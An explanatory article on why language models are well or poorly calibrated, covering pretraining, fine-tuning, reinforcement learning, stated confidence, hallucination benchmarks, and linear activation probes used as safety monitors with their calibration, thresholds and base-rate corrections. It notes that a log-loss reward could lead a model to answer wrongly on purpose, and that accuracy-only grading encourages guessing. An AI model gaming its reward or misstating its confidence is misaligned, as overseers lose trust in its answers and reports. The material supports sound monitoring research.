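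- Reinforcement learning and similar kinds of post-training can break calibration, because they do not minimise log loss.
- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the network often cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

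For each question, they sampled 50 replies using the model's own token probabilities. They extracted the short answer from each reply with simple text processing or a second language model. For the factual questions, they also used the second model to group answers that meant the same thing. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE on up to 10,000 questions per data set.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest. More accurate models were not better calibrated, although Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions.

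Step-by-step reasoning made calibration much worse on mathematics problems. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 with short answers, 0.031 with full sentences, and 0.203 with step-by-step reasoning. All three formats were tested on the same problems, so the subject matter can't explain the difference.

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the wrong attempts reach many different answers. Among 50 attempts, the right answer will almost always be the most common. The model's confidence is then about 60%, but its accuracy is close to 100%. This error is harmless to someone who only wants the most common answer, but someone who reviews low-confidence answers would check many correct ones unnecessarily.

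Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. One comparison used three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example conversations were better calibrated than a version trained further on people's preferences between replies. This fits the second prediction, because only the last stage used a loss that is not proper.

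Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the predictions. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, without any reasoning, the distribution of the original model's final answers to GSM8K problems. Where these predictions were accurate, the original model was well calibrated. They were least accurate when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The test does not use the correct answers, so it could help identify poor calibration on questions whose answers have not been checked. But the experiment covered only one family of models and one data set.

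### Rare facts and other hard cases

Questions about obscure facts are a harder test of calibration because a model may have seen each fact only once or twice. SimpleQA consists of factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested had low accuracy on it but were still well calibrated when they answered directly. When a model lacked the fact, its sampled answers tended to differ from one another, which lowered its confidence.

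A model can be well calibrated over a whole data set while being overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. According to the theory, a model will be calibrated separately on common and rare facts only if it can also easily distinguish the two. The SimpleQA results do not show whether models can do this within a mixed set of questions.

The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining text and that the right answers follow the same pattern as they do there. Common misconceptions break this assumption, because a model that predicts the text well will often repeat them. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA when models answer freely, although they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues reported good results on TruthfulQA, but they used prompts that listed the answer options.

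A base model's stated confidence is a clear exception. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models for the percentage chance that a given MMLU option was correct, the ECE was between 0.17 and 0.52. Pretraining teaches a model to write a percentage that is likely to follow the preceding text, whether or not it matches how often such answers are correct.

### Why billions of parameters do little harm

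The ratio of parameters to training examples, κ, is hard to define for a language model because it depends on what counts as an example. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested had 52 billion parameters and trained on 850 billion tokens. If each token is an example, κ is 0.06 and the model is not overparameterized. If each document is an example and averages 1,000 tokens, κ is about 60. Counting tokens overstates the number of independent examples, since neighbouring tokens are not independent, while counting documents understates it, since each document contains many predictions.

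Either way, κ was 65 times as large for this model as for the smallest one, which trained on the same amount of text. If the gap grew in proportion to κ, as it does in logistic regression with plenty of data, the larger model should have been much more overconfident, but it was better calibrated.

A likely reason is that pretraining uses most of its text only about once. The theory of logistic regression describes weights that minimise the loss on a fixed set of examples, and reaching those weights usually takes many passes. In a single pass, training corrects excess confidence, as it did for the small image network that always saw new pictures. Błasiok and colleagues argue that, with massive data sets, minimising the training loss is effectively the same as minimising the test loss.

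Nakkiran and colleagues also point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

This explanation is an argument by analogy. No theorem in the proportional limit covers transformers, the type of network these language models use, so theory cannot yet predict how large a model can be, or how many times it can be trained on the same text, before it becomes overconfident.

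### When the text repeats

Single-pass training may become less common. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training with plenty of computing power but too little new text, so models must train on the same text many times. If the single-pass explanation is right, enough repetition should make base models overconfident, and larger models should reach that point sooner.

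Experiments on repeated text partly support this, although they measured loss, not calibration. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. Each comparison held the total number of tokens fixed, so more repeats meant fewer distinct documents in the pool.

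The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. This peak occurred at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model but only 155 for the largest. If this trend continued, the peak would occur at about two repeats for a model with 34 billion parameters, but Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. They also found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so the effect does not depend on the details of transformers.

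A model's loss can rise without its calibration getting worse, because the increase may all be refinement error. For the largest model, an increase of 3% would be about 0.09 per token. Lowering a confidence of 70% to match a true accuracy of 60% reduces the loss by only 0.023, so an increase of 0.09 could include a serious calibration error or none.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) provides a stronger hint of overconfidence. In one experiment, a standard language model with 1 billion parameters made 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text eventually rose, but it kept improving at separating right from wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. The 110-layer image network of 2017, which was badly overconfident, also had rising loss and improving accuracy. The paper suggests overconfidence as a plausible cause of this pattern in the language model.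 In another experiment, with 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, models with 8 billion parameters overfitted more than those with 1 billion.

Moderate repetition seems to be much less harmful. In earlier work that Chudnovsky and colleagues cite, repeating a whole collection of text for about four passes barely increased the loss. In the diffusion paper, ten passes over 10 billion tokens did only mild harm. A direct test would compare the calibration of otherwise identical models after one pass and after many, as Carrell and colleagues did for images.

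## Language models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, with the same log loss as in pretraining, and then applying reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward replies more probable. Both stages can make the model overconfident. Fine-tuning repeats a small set of examples, so the model can overfit them. Reinforcement learning rewards right or preferred answers whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate, so even unlimited data would not calibrate the model.

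### Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples

Fine-tuning often uses far less text than pretraining and makes several passes over it. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 3,000 fine-tuning examples, κ, the number of parameters per example, is more than 2 million. Many developers train only a small set of added weights, but these usually still outnumber the examples.

Like the image network that made 100 passes over the same pictures, a language model that has memorised its training examples can keep lowering its loss on them by becoming more confident. If it reports 95% confidence on new questions but answers only 70% of them correctly, its log loss on those questions is 0.93, compared with 0.61 if it reported 70%. Berta and colleagues describe a common problem in which well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration during fine-tuning.

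The high-dimensional theory predicts that fine-tuned models will be overconfident. Fine-tuning minimises log loss on a fixed set of examples, using a model with many more weights than examples. In that setting, the weights of a logistic regression grow without bound. The theory doesn't predict how large the error will be in a transformer, but it suggests the usual remedies of more examples, fewer passes over the data and a temperature fitted on held-out data.

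### Rewarding the right answer

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single question, training maximises

average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/p(y) )

where p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, π(y) is the new probability and β is the penalty weight. The sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge.

Raising π(y) slightly changes this total at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)) − β, where r(y) is the average reward for answer y. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Solving for π(y) gives

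π(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, the new logit is the old logit plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose the model cannot tell apart a group of questions that all have the same two possible answers. The first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the base model gives them those probabilities. A right answer earns a reward of 1, so the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the first answer's logit rises from 0.41 to 2.41, and the model produces that answer about 92% of the time, even though it is still right only 60% of the time.

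| Penalty weight β | Probability of the first answer | How often it is right | Average reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 60% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.60 | 1.77 |

This helps someone who wants a single answer, because the model gives the better answer more often. It misleads anyone who reads the 92% as the probability that the answer is correct.

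Training on preferences between replies has a similar effect. Reward models usually make the difference in reward between two replies equal to the log odds that people prefer one to the other. If 60% prefer one reply, its reward is higher by 0.41. With β = 0.1 and equal base probabilities, the trained model gives that reply 98% of the time.

The formula contains neither the number of parameters nor the number of examples, so the high-dimensional theory does not cover this error. It resembles the error from an improper loss, where perfect training still produces wrong probabilities, and in principle the same kind of correction can work. With β = 0.1, base probabilities of 60%, 90% and 99% become 92%, 99.996% and almost exactly 100%. Dividing the new logits by 5 gives 62%, 88% and 95%, which are close to the true values except at 99%.

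That correction needs the exact probabilities. A model that assigns an answer a probability of 99.996% would almost certainly give it in all of 50 sampled replies, and so would a model that assigns it 99.94%, the value that a base probability of 80% becomes. Agreement among samples therefore no longer distinguishes answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 90% of the time.

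### Token probabilities after preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that four post-trained models were overconfident in the probabilities they assigned to the letters of multiple-choice answers. Vicuna had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the other three with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and no separate reward model.

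Xiao and colleagues attribute this to "preference collapse", in which preference training makes a model favour the chosen reply more strongly than people did. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right. The formula above predicts the exaggerated preference, but the carry-over to exam questions is their interpretation of the measurements.

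They then compared two repairs, temperature scaling and light fine-tuning with log loss on the correct letters (five passes over 3,000 questions). The table gives the ECE on 2,000 test questions of the same kinds.

| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | With light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
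| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

On a separate set of science questions, fine-tuning was clearly better than temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, but no better for the other two models. It did little harm to the models' other abilities. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned models won between 46% and 62% of comparisons with the originals.

These numbers probably overstate how miscalibrated the typical post-trained model is, because Xiao and colleagues picked models with notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was already decently calibrated.

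Heavier fine-tuning worked less well. When the training also covered the text of the questions, the Tulu model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, even with an explicit penalty on calibration error. On the science questions, its accuracy rose by only 2 points. Overfitting to the training data would explain this pattern. Xiao and colleagues instead propose a critical accuracy above which no model can be perfectly calibrated. This is hard to accept as a general limit, because a model with 83% accuracy could keep all its answers and assign each one 83% confidence. Its confidence would then match its accuracy, though it would no longer separate sure answers from doubtful ones.

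### Agreement among samples

Nakkiran and colleagues found that sampled replies from post-trained models also tend to agree with each other more often than they are correct. The more accurate of these models had smaller calibration errors, but mainly because an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate. Within that limit, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration. If accuracy is a reasonable proxy for scale, making a model larger does not undo the effect of post-training on calibration.

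The direction of the error also depended on the task. When post-trained models reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on school-level mathematics and overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems, so no single correction to the level of agreement would fix both errors. The underconfidence has the same cause as in base models that reason before answering.

### Stated confidence

Chatbot users usually see only the model's text, so the confidence number they can act on is the one the model writes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so many could not be answered from the text alone. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for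 diverging from the base model.

Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The ECE fell only because more of the answers were right. Its final value equals the model's error rate, and the stated confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model gets both results by giving nearly 100% confidence every time. On six other data sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

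The probabilities of the answer tokens were also far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. The model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time the model writes it. But a right answer still had a higher probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, so a correction fitted on held-out questions could have made these probabilities useful, which no correction could have done for the stated confidence.

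The same arithmetic matters for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions vetted by experts. A model that reports 90% confidence on every question and answers 10% correctly has an ECE of 0.80. If a later model also reports 90% on every question but answers 60% correctly, its ECE is 0.30, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Published calibration errors for the newest models on this exam are scarce. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, replaced the exam in its index with a revised set of 1,000 questions, so new results will not be directly comparable with old ones.

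### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number counts. If the model states a confidence q, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is a proper loss. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². It therefore also pays to choose the answer most likely to be right. In the example with two answers, the better answer earns 0.36 with an honest 60%, 0.26 with a claim of 92% and 0.20 with a claim of 100%. The worse answer earns at most 0.16.

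This scheme would fail if log loss replaced the Brier score. A model that is right 60% of the time and honestly reports 60% confidence would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence would earn 0. When its chance of being right is below about 65%, the model would earn the most by answering wrongly on purpose. This may happen less often in practice than the theory suggests. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that a model could exploit in this way, but did not show it happening on real data sets.

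The table compares the new reward with ordinary reinforcement learning and a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other data sets | ECE, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
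| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those in training, the new reward almost removed the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Training on mathematics problems reduced the calibration error less, from 0.26 to 0.10. When Damani and colleagues asked for several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences often added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent if only one of the answers can be right.

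The new reward still favours giving the likeliest answer every time, so samples agree too often and the model's output probabilities remain uncalibrated. Only the confidence it states reflects its uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead applies reinforcement learning to distributions over answers.

The confidence values a model produces at the start of training may also limit how well calibrated it becomes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model already produces. The usual algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply gives 95% confidence, the scores differ only in whether the answer is right, so training does not move the model towards a lower value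 such as 60%.

### Whether reasoning helps

When Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples, they found that step-by-step reasoning made base models worse calibrated. Stated confidence behaves differently because the model writes the number after the reasoning and can take that reasoning into account.

Damani and colleagues tested whether calibration improves when the model writes a passage analysing its own uncertainty before stating a number. For the model trained with the ordinary reward, adding the passage lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. For the model trained with the Brier score, removing it raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. The passage helped in all four comparisons, but the choice of reward mattered far more. The passage also roughly doubled the length of the replies on HotpotQA.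 *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

Damani and colleagues also review other studies, which have mixed results on whether reasoning improves calibration. Some found that reasoning models can improve their calibration by examining their own reasoning. One of these also found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident, and another study found that training models to reason often makes them worse at declining questions they can't answer. The reward used in training may partly explain the disagreement. Longer reasoning gives a model more evidence about its answer, but rewarding only correct answers doesn't train it to report confidence that matches that evidence.

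### Guessing and abstaining

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer.

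The table's entry for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The entries for the other three models come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
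| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

These figures do not measure calibration. A perfectly calibrated model might have 95% confidence on 60 questions and 25% on another 40. If it answers everything, it gets 67 right and 33 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 33/33, or 100%. If it keeps the same probabilities but declines to answer whenever its confidence is below one half, it gets 57 right, gets 3 wrong and declines 40, so the rate is 3/43, or 7%.

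A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, among the lowest on the list. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is about 57%. About 87% of the answers it gives would still be right.

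The rate reflects how a model was tuned, and tuning can change it quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. The effort setting may also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of only 4% at medium effort.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the tests developers care about reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, use this kind of grading.

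One proposal is to tell the model a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. This method reduced wrong answers for every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The scoring could favour the method when the questions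 stated the credit for abstaining.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores, because the rewards used in training would encourage guessing even if no benchmark existed. Some leaderboards have begun to change their scoring. In the October 2026 version of its index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

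Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule is closely related to the reward that Damani and colleagues used. An equivalent form of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a confidence of q and answers whenever q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

q × c + (1 − q²)/2

where c is again 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², which is the same as c − (q − c)². A test that drew its thresholds at random would therefore reward honest confidence just as the Brier score does, even if the model never wrote down a number.

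## Linear monitors trained on a model's activations

Because a language model's stated confidence is often unreliable, developers also train separate monitors on its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a logistic regression that uses the activations of one layer as its features. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. A layer has thousands of activations, but developers often have only hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. The high-dimensional theory of logistic regression therefore applies more directly to probes than to the networks they monitor.

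### Four published monitors

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to detect wrong answers to medical questions. The training data had 800 statements, a right and a wrong answer to each of 400 exam questions. Their ridge penalty corresponds to λ = 1/800.

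McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad reply could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training texts. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google now runs on Gemini. The team selected a nonlinear probe but compared it with linear ones.

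Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) built detectors of machine-written text in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They first projected each layer's 4,096 activations onto the 100 directions in which they vary most.

| Monitor | Features | Training examples | κ | Limit on the weights | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 800 | 5.1 | ridge penalty | average ECE 0.34 over four models |
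| High-stakes conversations | 8,192 | about 8,000 | 1.0 | early stopping | mostly underestimates the stakes |
| Cyberattack requests | not given | 3,175 | unknown | weight decay 0.003, 1,000 steps | not given |

A linear probe can fit any set of labels if it has at least as many features as training examples and the examples' activations are linearly independent. The medical and high-stakes probes are therefore at or beyond the separation threshold, and their confidence depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

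The medical probes are almost as overconfident as they could be. Mishra and colleagues tested them on statements in four writing styles, and the probes misclassified about 37% of the statements on average at a cutoff of 0.5. A logistic regression's ECE rises to its error rate as its weights grow without bound. The probes' measured ECE of 0.34 is close to that limit, so the penalty evidently did little to reduce their overconfidence.

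The high-stakes probes instead mostly underestimate how often conversations and medical records from other sources are high-stakes, so their calibration curves lie mostly above the diagonal. A weight vector that is too long would put the curve above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. An error mostly in one direction suggests a wrong offset, probably because the test texts differ from the ones GPT-4o wrote.

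Google's weight decay has almost no effect. In the usual form of the training algorithm, each step shrinks the weights by the decay rate times the learning rate of 0.0001, which adds up to 0.03% over 1,000 steps. The main limit on the weights is the short training run.

Compressing the activations lowers κ. With 1,500 training texts, Quaremba and colleagues reduced κ from 2.7 to 0.07 for each layer, and their probes detected machine-written text almost as well as before. But fewer features don't guarantee good calibration, because two classes that are very easy to tell apart can still be perfectly separable.

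### Mixing the score with noise

The method that Li and Sur call angular calibration corrects a probe using the angle θ between its learned weight vector and the true one. Let s be the probe's score for an input, divided by the standard deviation of its scores, and let σ be the link that turns the true score, scaled the same way, into a probability. The corrected probability is

E[ σ( cos θ · s + sin θ · Z ) ]

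where Z is standard normal noise and E is the average over it. If the learned direction is exactly right, sin θ is zero and the formula adds no noise. If it is at right angles to the true direction, the score drops out and every input gets the same probability, the overall frequency of the label.

This is the average true probability from the earlier gap formula, so with Gaussian features the correction removes the gap. The result is exact if θ is known, and holds in the proportional limit for any consistent estimate of θ. It applies to classifiers trained with various convex losses and penalties, including ridge logistic regression.

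Li and Sur's optimality theorem holds for any strictly proper loss, such as log loss or squared error. No other function of the same score has a lower expected loss, and in the limit the best function is unique.

To estimate the angle, a developer needs the covariance of the features, which they can measure on unlabelled texts, and a few held-out labels to determine the sign of the cosine. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, 100 held-out labels gave the wrong sign in 0.89% of trials.

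Li and Sur also tested the correction on features from frozen neural networks, a setting very similar to probing. The table gives the ECE.

| Source of the features | Examples | Features | Uncorrected | Angle correction | Platt scaling, 100 held-out | Platt scaling, 500 held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 300 | 512 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Sentence model | 800 | 384 | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
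| Chemistry model | 800 | 768 | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

Li and Sur simulated the labels and supplied the true angle, as they did in their test on crime statistics, so the angle column shows what the method could achieve with a better estimator.

### When Platt scaling reaches the same answer

Platt scaling needs no estimate of the angle. Li and Sur's proof that it converges to the same probabilities applies to a fixed, already trained classifier and has three conditions. The true link must have the form Φ(ax + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, Platt scaling must use that link too, and its search must include the correct slope and offset. When b = 0 the correct offset is zero and the correct slope is

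A = cos θ / ( R √(1 + a² sin² θ) )

where R is the standard deviation of the uncorrected scores, which equals the length of the weight vector if the features are independent with variance 1.

With a probit link (a = 1), an alignment of 0.6 and a weight length of 5, an input with a raw score of 5 gets an uncorrected probability of Φ(5), or more than 99.9999%.

1. With cos θ = 0.6, sin² θ is 0.64, so the square root is 1.281.
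2. The slope is 0.6 / (5 × 1.281) = 0.094.
3. The corrected score is 0.094 × 5 = 0.47, and Φ(0.47) is about 0.68.

Correction lowers the probe's near certainty to 68%. A raw score of 5 is only one standard deviation above this probe's average, so it is weak evidence. Even the highest-scoring input in a thousand would get a corrected probability of only about 93%. A monitor set to act only at 99% would almost never act, and no recalibration can change that without making the probabilities wrong.

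The sigmoid is close to a rescaled probit curve, so the formula is a good approximation for ordinary logistic regression. In Li and Sur's simulation, the formula predicted a slope of 0.30 and an offset of −0.16, and Platt scaling on 20,000 held-out examples gave 0.34 and −0.15. With only 100 held-out examples, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the classifier.

### Choosing a temperature

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* shows that choosing the temperature that minimises log loss on held-out data makes the model's observed log loss equal the log loss expected under its own probabilities. Clarté and colleagues' method, expectation consistency, instead chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy.

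Expectation consistency and log loss can give different temperatures when no single temperature corrects all the errors. Suppose half of a probe's predictions have a logit of 8 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a logit of 2 and are right 60% of the time. Expectation consistency gives a temperature of about 4.0 and confidences of 88% and 62%, whose two-point errors cancel in the average. Log loss puts more weight on the larger logits and gives a temperature of about 3.8, with confidences of 89% and 63%.

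Both methods fail if the held-out set contains no mistakes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* proves that log loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the correction makes every prediction certain. A probe that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 held-out examples. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never make the model more confident. Another is to add a small penalty to the fit.

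Temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted label. This is useful for an accurate image classifier but a drawback for a monitor with the wrong offset. The high-stakes probes have this problem, so they need Platt scaling instead.

### When recalibration does harm

A correction fitted on a small held-out set adds its own error. If a model is right on 90% of its confident predictions, an estimate of that figure from 200 held-out cases has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the model's confidence is already closer than that to its true accuracy, recalibration is likely to make it worse.

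Cavus (2026) found this in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, a study of models that predict loan defaults. In five of the nine data sets, the original models were poorly calibrated and recalibration helped. In two small data sets, with 1,000 and 1,319 cases, the original models were already well calibrated, and fitting the corrections on 200 to 264 cases raised the ECE. The test sets were equally small, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Cavus attributes the harm mainly to flexible methods such as isotonic regression, which can fit chance patterns in the held-out data.

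The medical probes show the same difference between methods, although their original calibration was so poor that both methods helped. With about 100 held-out statements, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.34 to 0.135, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues measured ECE on about 100 other statements. With a sample that small, even a perfectly calibrated probe could have an ECE of around 0.1, and much of the error left after Platt scaling may therefore be noise.

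### From a probability to a decision

A calibrated probability makes it possible to compare the costs of acting and not acting. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed harmful conversation costs M. If a conversation is harmful with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p)F on average and letting it through costs pM. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs $495, the threshold for flagging is 1% when a false flag leads only to a $5 review, and 50% when it blocks a customer at a cost of $495. The same probe can serve both purposes if its probabilities are calibrated.

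A developer can also send uncertain cases to a slower and better monitor. If that check costs r and is always right, checking is better than allowing the conversation when pM > r, and better than blocking it when (1 − p)F > r. If a check costs r = $5, a miss costs M = $1,000 and a wrongful block costs F = $100, the developer should check every conversation with p between 0.5% and 95%.

Kramár and colleagues use a system of this form, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model examines the prompts with intermediate scores. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. McKenzie and colleagues also sent uncertain cases to a second monitor, but they selected those nearest the median score because a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the most uncertain ones.

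### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train and test monitors on balanced data, with as many harmful examples as harmless ones, but in use harmful cases may be rare. Even a perfectly calibrated probability from balanced data is then far too high. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

odds in use = odds on the training data × (harmful-to-harmless ratio in use) / (harmful-to-harmless ratio in training)

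A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the training data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, but only one conversation in a thousand is harmful in use, the ratio of harmful to harmless falls from 1 to 1/999. The corrected odds are 19/999, a probability of about 1.9%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not. If 19% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones score about 95%, then 19 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones get that score.

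The best high-stakes probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. On a balanced test set, about 98% of its flags would be correct. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 4% would be. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend such probes as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to some extra computation.

The base-rate correction subtracts a constant from the logit, 6.9 in this example. Platt scaling can learn that constant from a random sample of real traffic, but temperature scaling cannot. The sample has to be large. Even 10,000 labelled conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, which would leave the estimated odds uncertain by about a third. The correction also assumes that harmful and harmless conversations in deployment each resemble the training examples of their kind.

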